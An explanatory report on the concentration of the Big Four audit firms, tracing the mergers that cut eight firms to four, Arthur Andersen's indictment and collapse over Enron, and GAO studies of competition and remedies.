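# Big Four concentration and the limits on punishing audit firms

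## What an audit is, and how eight large firms became five

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY (formerly Ernst & Young), KPMG and PwC, the four largest audit networks in the world. Each is a group of legally separate national firms that share a name and working methods. Together they check the accounts of almost every large publicly traded company. In the United States, their clients made 99 percent of all public-company sales, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by GAO, the investigative agency of Congress.

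Such a narrow market makes it hard to discipline any of the four firms. Large companies must have an auditor by law, and few other firms can do the work. A regulator that closes one of the four for bad auditing therefore takes a supplier away from the companies and investors it set out to protect. Prosecutors and regulators have faced this problem since 2002, when Arthur Andersen, then one of five large firms, collapsed. Governments may face a similar problem if they come to depend on the few organisations able to test advanced AI systems.

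### The audit and its buyer

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, the record of what it earned, owns and owes. An audit is an independent accounting firm's examination of those statements, and it ends in a published opinion on whether they give a fair picture under the accounting rules. According to *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, auditors first learn how the company controls its own bookkeeping. They then inspect records, observe procedures, question staff and seek confirmations. If the evidence does not support the opinion, they must either get the company to change its statements or decline to issue the standard report. Auditors offer reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that the statements contain no "material" misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to matter to an investor.

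American listed companies have had to buy audits since the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Investors cannot inspect the books themselves, and the Supreme Court, in a passage the SEC quotes, said the requirement was meant to encourage them to invest by removing their fear of relying on false information. The requirement also affects the market, because companies cannot go without an auditor even when auditors are scarce or expensive.

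A company pays for its own audit. In the United States, its audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, according to *Auditor independence a cornerstone of audit quality* from the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession. This means the managers whose figures are being audited do not choose the auditor. But the company still pays, and the investors who rely on the audit opinion have little direct say over the firm that gives it. Much therefore depends on whether outside authorities can punish poor work.

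### Who can punish an audit firm

Federal prosecutors can charge the firm itself with a crime, as they did with Andersen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 preserves the SEC's power to take legal, administrative or disciplinary action against any registered audit firm.

The same act created a specialist regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to replace a system in which the profession largely policed itself. The board sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them, and firms must register with it before auditing companies within its jurisdiction, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Under the statute, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, the board can fine a firm, limit what it may do, temporarily suspend its registration or permanently revoke it. Revocation would stop a large firm from auditing American listed companies.

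The PCAOB imposed $17.6 million in penalties in auditing cases in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026). Enforcement was light that year, with only five cases completed after the board's chair left in the summer. But even in 2002, the Big Four had combined global revenue of more than $47 billion, and the 2025 penalties against firms of every size equal less than 0.05% of that. In November 2026 the board set up five enforcement units, one of them for global network firms, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*.

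Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, can fine firms and bar them from audit work. In any country, investors or clients who lost money may also sue the auditor for damages. Large audit firms have mostly been partnerships, which cannot raise money by selling shares to the public, so a very large award would reduce the capital that the partners supplied.

### Eight firms become six, 1987–1989

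In the mid-1980s the leading group had eight members: Arthur Andersen, Arthur Young, Coopers & Lybrand, Deloitte Haskins & Sells, Ernst & Whinney, Peat Marwick Mitchell, Price Waterhouse and Touche Ross. Peat Marwick was the first to merge. In 1986 it agreed to join Klynveld Main Goerdeler (KMG), a network well established in Europe, and the two announced the deal on 1 January 1987. It was the largest merger the accounting business had seen, according to KPMG's *Our history*. KMG was not one of the eight, so the number of leading firms did not change, but the new KPMG became the largest accounting firm in the world, with a European network that none of its rivals could match.

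Six of the other seven explored mergers in 1989. In June Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young, ranked fourth and sixth in the United States, formed Ernst & Young, which overtook KPMG. In August the two smallest, Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross, formed Deloitte & Touche, which ranked third. These two mergers reduced the eight firms to six. Andersen and Price Waterhouse also held talks but gave them up in September.

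GAO asked current and former partners why the firms had merged. They said their clients were expanding abroad, and a merger was the quickest way to fill gaps in a firm's international coverage. Ernst & Whinney, for example, had a network around the Pacific that Arthur Young lacked. Another reason was industry knowledge, as Ernst & Whinney specialised in healthcare and Arthur Young in technology. The partners also cited the high cost of computer systems, new audit methods and staff training, which a bigger firm could spread over more partners' capital.

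These explanations were given after the event by people with an interest in how the mergers look. Another reason they gave, less flattering and probably more revealing, is that firms merged to keep their place in the ranking. The firms feared that foreign affiliates would leave for a bigger network, so each merger put pressure on those still without a partner. The creation of Deloitte & Touche left Coopers & Lybrand as the second smallest of the six, and it eventually merged with the smallest, Price Waterhouse.

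### Six firms become five, 1997–1998

Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand signed their merger agreement on 17 September 1997. The Independent reported that the combined firm would have revenue of $13 billion, 8,500 partners and 135,000 staff. Price Waterhouse was strong in South America and in auditing energy companies, while Coopers was strong in Europe and in telecommunications.

Ernst & Young and KPMG began their own talks eight days later. According to a news report that Going Concern reproduced, Colin Sharman, KPMG's worldwide chairman, told reporters that the rival merger had of course influenced the timing. Stephen Butler, who ran KPMG in the United States, made the more familiar argument in The Atlanta Constitution that global clients needed a firm that could follow them anywhere, with greater financial strength and a wider range of services.

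If both deals had gone through, six firms would have become four in a single year. The European Commission, which had to approve the deals, examined that prospect before ruling on either. Its investigators had found that large companies chose almost entirely among the Big Six, because only those firms had the geographic reach, specialist staff and reputation that capital markets expected. Companies that put an audit out to tender usually considered only three or four of the six suitable. The *Commission Decision of 20 May 1998* (1998) records a preliminary view that the two mergers together could produce "collective dominance", in which a few suppliers act in parallel instead of competing.

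Ernst & Young and KPMG called off their merger on 13 February 1998. Both firms blamed the regulators, saying that inquiries in the United States, Europe, Australia, Switzerland, Canada and Japan would have taken months and might have ended in conflicting decisions, according to Accountancy Age's *Online Newsflash*. They also cited the cost of joining two cultures. Sam Szlezinger, one of Ernst & Young's competition lawyers, described the withdrawal as a commercial decision rather than a legal one in The Lawyer's *Merger failure reignites accountants legal plans*. No regulator had prohibited the deal, so competition law was probably at most part of the reason it failed.

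The Commission then cleared the Price Waterhouse merger. It reasoned that five firms would remain, and that tacit coordination among more than three or four suppliers is too complicated to last. It also cited evidence that clients did change auditors: 69 of the 1,600 largest British companies had moved from one Big Six firm to another between 1993 and 1997. That is roughly one company in a hundred each year, a low rate on which to base a finding of competition. A recent court judgment had also put a heavy burden of proof on the Commission in such cases, and it concluded only that it had found no conclusive proof of harm.

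The new firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, began work on 1 July 1998, reducing the Big Six to the Big Five. Roger Trapp was already asking in *Why bigger is not always beautiful* whether a Big Four or even a Big Two might follow. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four firms, at the limit of what the Commission had thought safe.

### How concentrated is a market of five, or four?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 100² = 10,000 for a monopoly.

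If *n* firms have equal shares, each holds 100/*n* percent, and the index is *n* × (100/*n*)², or 10,000/*n*. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and four score 4 × 25² = 2,500.

| Equal firms | Share of each | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| Six | 16.7% | 1,667 |
| Five | 20% | 2,000 |
| Four | 25% | 2,500 |

In 1998, American officials assessed concentration using the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (1992). A 1997 revision had not changed the passages on concentration. The Department of Justice treated a market with an index below 1,000 as unconcentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of equal-sized firms crosses the upper threshold when their number falls from six to five. If a merger left the index above 1,800 and raised it by more than 100 points, officials would presume that it was likely to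 create or strengthen market power, meaning the ability to hold prices above the competitive level.

Real firms are unequal in size, and a merger makes them more so. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. The Irish figures in the annex to the European Commission's decision illustrate this, though American guidelines did not apply there. Coopers had 14.5 percent of the six firms' revenue and Price Waterhouse had 19.6 percent. Combining them added 2 × 14.5 × 19.6, or about 568 points, which raised the index for the six from about 1,746 to about 2,314.

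The presumption could be rebutted. The Justice Department also considered whether new competitors could enter and whether a merger would bring real savings, and it let the Price Waterhouse deal proceed. GAO did not review the department's analysis, so its study does not explain how officials weighed these points. The guidelines also warned that their thresholds imply more precision than the economics can support.

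### Four firms on paper, two in practice

The HHI describes the whole market, but a particular company looking for a new auditor may have far fewer firms to choose from, mainly because of the rules on auditor independence. In the United States, an accounting firm does not count as independent if it sells certain other services to the company it audits or to that company's affiliates, according to *Who watches watchers*, by Lee and Crenshaw, who were then SEC commissioners. The rules are meant to stop auditors from checking their own work, or from going easy on a client whose consulting fees they want to keep.

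Suppose KPMG audits a manufacturer whose accounting software was designed and installed by EY. If the manufacturer wants to replace KPMG, it cannot appoint EY, because EY would be auditing figures produced by its own system. That leaves Deloitte and PwC. A market of four equal firms has a concentration index of 2,500, but this manufacturer can choose between only two, and a market of two equal firms has an index of 5,000.

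Conflicts like this were common by the time the mergers ended. Management consulting made up an average of 45 percent of the Big Five's revenue in 1998, compared with 11 percent for the Big Eight in 1975. By 2003, three of the Big Four had sold or spun off consulting businesses, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had tightened the limits on what an auditor could sell to its client.

Cancelling EY's contract would not always solve the manufacturer's problem either. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, stressed that an auditor must have been independent for every year that a filing includes. Work that has already finished may therefore still disqualify a firm. He had earlier urged audit firms to consider how long-term consulting contracts with companies they do not audit could affect their independence later, according to Mondaq's *SEC chief accountant emphasizes importance of auditor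 independence* (2021). A company that wants a real choice of auditor has to keep at least one suitable firm free of such work well in advance.

The list of possible auditors can shrink further. GAO imagined an oil company that uses one of the Big Four as its auditor and another to run its internal audit, the company's own checks on its controls. The company wants to change auditors, but a third firm declines to bid because it serves only small companies in that industry. That leaves one candidate, which very probably knows it is the only one.

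A forced closure would hurt companies in this position most. If a regulator shut PwC, the manufacturer could choose only Deloitte. PwC's own clients would all be looking for a new auditor at once, and each could approach the three remaining large firms, except any that sold it consulting. Banks and insurers told the European Commission that a new auditor generally needed two to three years to become fully competent in their business. The Commission thought much of that delay would follow a change of auditor in any industry.

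## How criminal charges ended Arthur Andersen, 2002–2005

Arthur Andersen collapsed within months of a criminal charge in 2002, and its clients had to find new auditors. The firm had global revenue of more than $9 billion and audited about 2,400 American public companies, including Enron, an energy company that had ranked as the country's seventh-largest corporation.

### Enron and the shredding

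On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts) by $1.2 billion. Its share price plunged. The SEC opened an inquiry the next day, and on 19 October Enron told its auditors at Andersen about it. The SEC was interested in Enron's "special purpose entities", separate legal vehicles that kept transactions off the company's own books. According to prosecutors, Andersen had helped set them up.

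Law professor Kathleen Brickey recounts in *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (2003) that senior partners held a conference call on 20 October and agreed to assemble documents that might help Enron answer the SEC. Three days later the Enron team began destroying documents on a large scale. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, called an urgent meeting to start the work. Prosecutors alleged that staff carried trunks of paper out of Enron's building for shredding, and that Andersen's offices in Chicago, Portland and London joined in. The SEC served a subpoena on 8 November, and the next day Duncan's secretary e-mailed staff and told them to stop shredding.

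Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen told the SEC and the Justice Department about its shredding of Enron documents on 4 January 2002, and told the public on 10 January.

Andersen never accepted that the shredding was the firm's crime. In statements collected in Fox News' *Raw Data Statements by Arthur Andersen*, it said the Enron team had consulted no senior officials, had shredded openly, and had first checked that the boxes held no formal audit files. Brickey finds this unconvincing. Duncan was a senior manager, and he later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Partners in other cities had also taken an e-mail from Andersen's legal department as a signal to start destroying Enron papers.

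### Why prosecutors charged the whole firm

A federal grand jury in Houston indicted the Andersen partnership on 7 March 2002 on one count of obstruction of justice. The Justice Department unsealed the indictment a week later, so both dates appear in accounts of the case (ABC News, *Arthur Andersen Indicted in Enron Case*). The maximum penalty was five years' probation and a $500,000 fine, which was less than 0.01 percent of Andersen's annual revenue.

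In the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002), Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson said that before charging an organisation, prosecutors weigh factors such as the seriousness of the offence, how far the wrongdoing spread, the organisation's past conduct and the need to deter others.

Andersen had a poor record before Enron. In 1996 it paid $10.3 million to settle federal fraud charges over its work for Colonial Realty, a property company. The settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back or later drop a criminal charge if the firm meets their conditions. In June 2001 Andersen settled an SEC fraud case over its audits of Waste Management, which had to correct its reported earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen paid $7 million and accepted a court order not to break the securities laws again, four months before the Enron shredding began.

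The SEC also suspended four Andersen partners over Waste Management. By the time it announced the sanctions, Andersen had promoted one of the four to manage the firm's risks worldwide, and he wrote the policy on keeping and destroying documents that became central to the Enron case. This is the best evidence for the prosecutors' position. Authorities had already tried fines, suspensions, a court order and a deferred prosecution, and none had made the firm more careful.

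Andersen's lawyers objected that the government was punishing people who had done nothing. The firm's trial lawyer, Rusty Hardin, spoke on CNN (2002) of the "disastrous effect" on 28,000 employees. But prosecutors could not charge only the Houston office, which was at fault, because it was part of a single American partnership and had no separate legal existence. Under federal law, a firm is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and on its behalf, however junior they are. Andersen reportedly proposed to spin off the Houston office so that prosecutors could charge it alone, but they refused. Brickey doubts that a spin-off would have worked, because the whole partnership was the only legal entity at the time of the shredding.

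### The failed plea talks

Andersen wanted a second deferred prosecution agreement. It offered to reform its management, accept an outside monitor and discipline everyone responsible for the shredding. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, drew up a plan to separate auditing from consulting and remove the firm's top managers.

Andersen's talks with the Justice Department before the indictment ended when the department's deadline for a guilty plea passed. The firm was still negotiating with the SEC, which had given no assurance that it would let a convicted firm go on auditing public companies. Talks with the department resumed in April and collapsed in the middle of the month. Prosecutors insisted that Andersen admit wrongdoing as a firm. They also wanted to be able to revive the case for three years if Andersen broke the agreement, and Andersen wanted a shorter period.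 A week later Andersen offered to admit that some of its employees had done wrong, and the department rejected the offer.

Brickey blames the firm for much of this, pointing to its combative publicity campaign and its refusal to admit guilt. But Andersen feared that state regulators, who license accounting firms, would respond to a deal by revoking its licences. The admission that would satisfy prosecutors might therefore have closed the firm almost as surely as a conviction. Andersen was also badly organised to decide quickly, because its partners had to agree on terms and it was at times unclear who had the authority to negotiate for them.

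### How a charge empties an audit firm

Most companies can keep operating while they await trial on criminal charges, but an audit firm has much more trouble doing so because the charges give its clients and partners reason to leave immediately and possible rescuers reason to back out.

Under SEC rules, a felony conviction would have barred Andersen from auditing public companies unless the commission granted a waiver. A company that stayed with Andersen in March 2002 therefore risked finding that the firm could not sign its audit opinion the following winter. It would then have to look for a new auditor at the same time as every other client that had waited. Leaving early was sensible even for a company that thought Andersen innocent, much as depositors may withdraw money from a sound bank because they expect others to do so.

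Companies buy audits partly to persuade investors, so an audit is worth less to them if investors distrust the auditor. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes a model by Beyer and colleagues in which investors judge an auditor's integrity from all of its reports, so the share prices of its other clients fall when investors learn of one bad audit. A board may then want to change firms even if it has no complaint about its own audit.

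Partners can leave too, and their clients often follow. GAO surveyed large companies in 2003 and received replies from 34 that had been with Andersen. Half of them had moved to the firm their former Andersen partner had joined. The sample is small, but it shows how a client could change firms and keep the partner who knew its books, while Andersen lost both the fees and the partner's expertise.

The firm then has little money to keep going while it waits. As a partnership it cannot issue shares, and accounting firms told GAO that they often lack the collateral for large loans. An audit firm depends mainly on its staff and reputation, rather than on property it could borrow against. Meanwhile it must keep paying salaries, rent and lawyers. A merger with a richer firm might have solved this problem, but The Wall Street Journal, which Brickey cites, reported on 14 March that Deloitte and Ernst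 & Young had broken off merger talks with Andersen over concerns about liability.

None of these steps requires a guilty verdict. Andersen's lawyers argued that the indictment alone would destroy the firm. Asked about this, Thompson replied that serious charges have serious consequences and that it would be unfortunate if anyone could claim to be "too big or too important" to indict.

### What the government knew about the market

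At the same news conference a reporter asked whether prosecutors had considered the financial markets and the roughly 2,300 public companies that might lose their auditor. Thompson said only that they had considered a number of factors. He declined to say whether they had consulted the SEC.

GAO looked into whether prosecutors had consulted the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had reviewed the Price Waterhouse merger four years earlier. Officials from the Antitrust and Criminal Divisions commented orally on a draft of GAO's study and gave more information about how far prosecutors had coordinated with antitrust staff and considered the effect on competition. GAO changed its wording in response, but the published study describes it as "unclear" whether prosecutors consulted the Antitrust Division and how much say it had. Someone may have estimated what would happen to the market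 without Andersen, but there is no public evidence of it.

When Andersen was indicted in March, many companies were about to file their annual accounts, and the SEC moved quickly to reassure the firm's clients. Temporary rules let clients that could not get an audit in time file unaudited statements by the deadline and supply audited ones later. The rules gave these companies time to look for a new auditor but did not encourage them to stay with Andersen.

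### Where the clients went

GAO traced 1,085 public companies that left Andersen between October 2001 and December 2002. The table shows their new auditors by company size.

| Client's total assets | Clients that moved | To the Big Four | To smaller firms | Big Four share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 86 | 85 | 1 | 99% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 180 | 5 | 97% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 111 | 5 | 96% |
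| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 291 | 26 | 92% |
| Under $100 million | 381 | 271 | 110 | 71% |
| All | 1,085 | 938 | 147 | 86% |

Smaller firms gained almost none of the largest clients. Global Crossing, which chose Grant Thornton, was the only company with assets above $5 billion to move to a smaller firm. The 147 clients that moved to smaller firms were spread across 52 of them, and three-quarters of these clients had assets of less than $100 million.

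Ernst & Young took the most former Andersen clients, with 286, followed by KPMG with 272, Deloitte with 221 and PricewaterhouseCoopers with 159. The clients that went to PricewaterhouseCoopers were larger, with average assets of $3.9 billion, compared with $1.5 billion at Ernst & Young. Andersen's punishment left the surviving firms larger and harder to replace. After its exit, the concentration index for the whole market, measured by clients' sales, stood at 2,566, slightly above the 2,500 for four equal firms.

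The figures also show that the Big Four absorbed several hundred large clients in little more than a year, probably in part because they could hire Andersen staff who already knew the work. But GAO counted only companies that had found a new auditor, so its table does not show how long the search took or what it cost. Andersen's former clients also had four large firms to approach, whereas only three would remain if one of the Big Four closed.

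### Was the indictment the cause?

GAO attributes the exodus of clients, partners and staff to the indictment. The rival explanation is that Andersen's business depended on trust, which it lost over Enron, and that the firm would have failed even if prosecutors had not charged it.

Some clients certainly left before the charge. GAO began its count in October 2001 because companies had started leaving once the firm came under suspicion. But its totals cover the next fifteen months as a whole, so they do not show how many left before March and how many after.

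If investors lost trust in Andersen's work when they learned of the shredding, two months before the indictment, the shares of its other clients should have fallen then. Chaney and Philipich (2002) tested this in *Shredded Reputation* with an event study, which estimates how a share would normally have moved over a few days and treats any difference as the effect of the news. Over the three days beginning on 10 January 2002, when Andersen admitted the shredding, its other clients' shares fell by a statistically significant amount. The shares of clients audited by the Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell further. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of the quality of Andersen's audits.

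In an event study, other news from the same three days can also move share prices. *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal* (Nelson and colleagues, 2008) challenges the conclusion about reputation on these grounds. Other news could explain the Houston result, for example. An office in Houston is likely to have many energy clients, so bad news for the energy industry that week would make its clients' shares fall further than the rest, whatever investors thought of their auditor.

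Even if Andersen's troubles did cause its clients' shares to fall in January, the fall does not prove that investors had lost trust in its audits. Because investors can sue over a bad audit, the auditor is also a kind of insurer. If investors expected claims over Enron to drain Andersen's capital, that insurance was worth less, and the clients' shares should have fallen even if investors still thought the audits were sound.

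The share prices of Andersen's clients moved again in March, when news of the indictment came out. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* examines a broad sample of these clients and finds that their prices fell on the news, and fell more where the fees a client paid gave investors reason to doubt its auditor's independence. This suggests that Andersen still had some reputation to lose in March. It also makes the two explanations hard to separate, because the indictment may have done its damage partly by confirming what investors already suspected.

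An audit firm can also fail without a criminal charge. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990. Academics GAO cited in 2008 attributed this partly to a series of lawsuits that ruined the firm's reputation and left it unable to win new work. Andersen also faced dozens of lawsuits, and fear of liability had driven off two possible merger partners by the day its indictment became public.

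The indictment probably turned a serious decline into a collapse. Without it, Andersen might have survived as a smaller firm, which was the aim of Volcker's plan. But that plan required the Justice Department to drop the prosecution, the SEC to settle its civil case, and the partners to stay on for less money, so dropping the charge alone might not have saved the firm.

### The verdict and its reversal

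The trial opened in Houston in May 2002, and after six weeks the jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. The firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August, while its legally separate foreign firms joined rival networks. By then fewer than 3,000 of Andersen's 28,000 American partners and employees remained, mainly to collect unpaid bills, cancel leases and defend lawsuits.

An appeals court upheld Andersen's conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it on 31 May 2005. The law it was convicted under did not cover every kind of shredding. According to the summary of the Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), Andersen was accused of "corruptly" persuading its employees to withhold or alter documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. The trial judge had to tell the jury what "corruptly" meant.

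The Supreme Court found two faults in the judge's instructions to the jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005). The jury could convict Andersen without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, and without connecting the shredding to any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind. Companies routinely tell staff to discard old files, some of which might later interest an investigator, and under these instructions even an honest manager who gave such an order might have been guilty. The court called it "striking how little culpability the instructions required", as quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005).

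The justices ruled that the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. They did not find Andersen innocent, and a properly instructed jury might still have convicted the firm. But by then Andersen's audit practice had been closed for almost three years, and no court could reopen it. Prosecutors knew this when they considered charging KPMG that summer.

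## What US government studies found, 2003–2008

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed weeks before Andersen stopped auditing public companies, required GAO to study the mergers of the large audit firms and their effects. GAO published that study in July 2003 and a second, on its own initiative, in January 2008. Both times, it found that large companies had few auditors to choose from but little evidence that this had raised their fees or worsened their audits.

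### The 2003 study

Congress wanted to know why the firms had merged and what consolidation had done to competition, to the cost, quality and independence of audits, and to companies' ability to raise capital. It also asked what kept smaller firms from competing for the largest clients.

GAO measured concentration from 1988 to 2002 using *Who Audits America*, a directory of public companies and their auditors. It also interviewed 20 audit committee chairs and surveyed large companies and accounting firms. Only 47 of the 96 eligible accounting firms replied. Companies had only recently begun to disclose what they paid their auditors, so GAO had to estimate fee levels from the firms' total audit revenue, which included work for private companies. It called the result a rough proxy.

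The figures on concentration were much clearer. In 1988 the four largest firms audited companies that made 63 percent of all public-company sales, and the next four audited another 35 percent. The top four's share rose to 71 percent by 1997 and 99 percent by 2002, when they had no significant smaller competitor. They also audited over 78 percent of public companies, up from 51 percent in 1988. The index of market concentration rose with the mergers of 1989 and 1998 and again when Andersen closed. It ended well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

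Companies in some industries had even less choice of auditor. Measured by clients' assets, the two leading auditors of petroleum and coal companies held 61.7 percent of that market in 1997 and 94.6 percent in 2002. GAO cautioned that a firm can have a high share by auditing only a few very large companies.

GAO called the market a "tight oligopoly", in which four sellers hold more than 60 percent and others find it hard to enter. It pointed out that American markets for breakfast cereal, beer and rental cars had a similar structure. Market shares alone do not show whether sellers in such a market compete fiercely or keep prices high together.

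### A market in which only price matters

GAO therefore asked whether four firms could dominate the market even if clients cared only about price. It used a model published in 1998 by the accounting researchers Rajib Doogar and Robert Easley, who updated it with 2002 data on 5,448 industrial companies and ran the simulations for GAO.

In the model, each audit firm has a fixed number of partners and can hire as many staff as it needs. The ratio of staff to partners determines the firm's costs. The model uses the logarithm of a client's assets to measure the size of the audit, because a company with ten times the assets does not need ten times the work.

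Each firm bids the extra cost of taking on a client, and the client pays the second-lowest bid, because the lowest bidder only has to match its nearest rival. The client with the most to gain from changing auditors moves first. The computer then recalculates every firm's costs, finds the next client that could get a lower price, and repeats until none can.

The Big Four had 64.0 percent of clients in the simulation, compared with 62.2 percent in reality. Among companies with assets above $250 million, they had 96.3 percent in the simulation and 97.0 percent in reality. The model left out reputation, expertise and foreign offices, the reasons companies usually give for choosing a large firm.

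The match was less close for individual firms. The table shows each firm's share, measured by the logarithm of clients' assets, when clients can change auditors at no cost.

| Firm | Actual share, 2002 | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 14.9% | 22.0% |
| Ernst & Young | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| KPMG | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| Big Four together | 68.0% | 70.2% |

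When GAO assumed that changing auditors added 20 percent or more to the cost, the four firms' clients in the simulation stayed with them, so the simulated market shares exactly matched the real ones. The match is therefore not evidence about competition.

Even if market shares perfectly matched a model with free switching, that would not show that the real firms compete. If the four had secretly agreed to keep their existing clients and charge everyone 25 percent more, market shares would not have changed, and the model would have fit just as well. To detect such an agreement, GAO would have needed to compare fees with the cost of the work, and it had little data on either.

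The model shows that price competition could produce a market with four dominant firms, so concentration alone does not prove collusion. GAO claimed only that the concentration was "not necessarily inconsistent" with price competition, and that it had so far found no evidence of harm to competition.

GAO also used the model to test whether merging the five next-largest firms would create a strong rival to the Big Four. At best, their combined share rose from 8.6 to 11.2 percent.

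### What large companies said in 2003

GAO's *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003) gives the final results of the company survey. GAO wrote to the chief financial officers of 249 companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, and 159 replied. All were clients of the Big Four. Of those who answered each question, 88 percent said they would not consider a smaller audit firm, and 94 percent said they had three or fewer alternatives to their current auditor.

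Forty-three percent of the finance chiefs said they had too few options for an auditor and 57 percent said they had enough, though 86 percent would have preferred more than four large firms. Almost all said their audit fees had risen over the previous decade. Forty-seven percent thought consolidation had pushed fees up, and 46 percent thought it had made little or no difference. They could only guess at this effect, because they did not know what they would have paid in a market with eight large firms.

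Many respondents also had little recent experience looking for an auditor. Excluding companies that had to switch auditors when Andersen collapsed, respondents had kept the same firm for an average of 25 years. GAO did not generalize the results to all large companies, because those that had not replied might have answered differently.

### The 2008 study

GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) uses better data. Companies now disclosed their audit fees, so GAO could measure the market by what clients paid. It also surveyed a random sample of public companies of all sizes, mostly through their audit committee chairs, and received 406 usable responses, a 73 percent response rate. It could therefore generalise to more than 6,000 companies, with a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points for most results.

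The Big Four's share of companies with annual revenue below $100 million fell from 44 percent in 2002 to 22 percent in 2006, partly because the large firms were short of staff and dropped small clients or raised their fees. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, their share was still 98 percent. The concentration index for the whole market, measured by fees, fell slightly from about 2,390 in 2002 to 2,300 in 2006. These figures cannot be compared with the 2,566 in the earlier study because GAO based that figure on clients' sales.

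In GAO's later survey, 82 percent of large companies said they could choose among three audit firms at most, and roughly six in ten thought there was too little competition for their audits. Fifty-seven percent said they did not have enough firms to choose from, compared with 43 percent in 2003. This increase is only suggestive, because the two surveys questioned different kinds of people and the 2003 survey was not representative.

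When large companies did change auditors, they rarely left the Big Four. Of the 95 that left a Big Four firm between January 2003 and June 2007, 88 moved to another Big Four firm and seven chose a midsize firm.

For companies with revenue above $1 billion, the median audit fee as a share of assets nearly tripled between 2000 and 2006. To test whether concentration had caused the increase, GAO built a statistical model of the fees paid by over 12,000 companies. The model compared industries with more and less concentrated audit markets, controlling for differences such as company size.

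In general, companies in more concentrated industries did not pay more for audits. GAO found that the largest companies paid only about 0.5 percent more if the concentration index in their industry was 10 percent above average. That is about $16,000 on a fee of $3.16 million, the median for companies with revenue above $1 billion. By comparison, companies that had the new audit of internal controls, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required, paid roughly 45 percent more than those that did not.

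This is fairly good evidence that the new audit work drove up fees more than differences in concentration did, but weaker evidence that the Big Four were not overcharging. The same four firms led the market in almost every industry, so GAO could not compare their fees with those in a market led by eight firms. The model also adjusted for each year separately, to remove the effect of changes that raised everyone's fees. If Andersen's exit had let the surviving firms charge all their clients more, that adjustment would have hidden much of the increase. GAO said it could not conclude from the data that fees were competitive overall.

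Most people who discussed audit quality with GAO thought it had improved, and some credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. GAO found no compelling need for immediate action and made no recommendations.

### Why no remedy had wide support

GAO collected proposals from academics and business groups and asked audit firms, companies, investors and former regulators for their views. In July 2007 it also brought together 18 people from these groups to discuss the proposals. The table lists the proposals and the main objections.

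| Proposal | Purpose | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies change audit firms periodically | Reduce concentration | Large companies would move to another of the Big Four, and costs would rise |
| Make audit firms publish their finances | Reveal overcharging | The accounts would not show whether fees were too high |
| Break up the largest firms | Reduce concentration | The new firms might lack the scale and expertise for complex audits |
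| Cap auditors' liability | Avoid losing a firm | Auditors would have less reason to be careful, and investors could recover less |
| Punish responsible individuals instead of the firm | Avoid losing a firm | Firms would have less to fear from committing fraud, and lawsuits could still ruin them |
| Reword the audit opinion to show its uncertainty | Avoid losing a firm | The new wording might confuse readers and leave the legal risk unchanged |
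| Have insurers cover investors' losses and hire the auditors | Avoid losing a firm | Insurers might not want the business, and securities law would have to change |
| Let outsiders own audit firms | Help smaller firms grow | Outside owners might compromise independence, and firms were shorter of staff than of capital |
| Create a shared office of technical experts | Help smaller firms grow | Experts were scarce, and the office could face lawsuits over bad advice |
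| Make state licensing rules uniform | Help smaller firms grow | States might not all agree, and the existing rules did not stop firms from competing |
| Accredit capable smaller firms | Help smaller firms grow | The cost and paperwork might outweigh the benefit |

The proposals for avoiding the loss of a firm would also weaken firms' incentive to avoid bad audits. A liability cap makes a firm more likely to survive a bad audit, but it also reduces the fear of ruin, which is one of the firm's reasons to audit carefully. Ruling out criminal charges against firms has the same drawback. One former regulator told GAO that it would give firms a "safe harbor to commit fraud".

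A break-up that left eight firms able to audit the largest companies would let prosecutors close one with less damage to the market. In GAO's 2003 survey, 79 percent of the companies that answered the question opposed government action to break up the Big Four. But these companies would have borne much of the disruption, and GAO did not ask them to weigh it against the benefit of being able to punish a firm.

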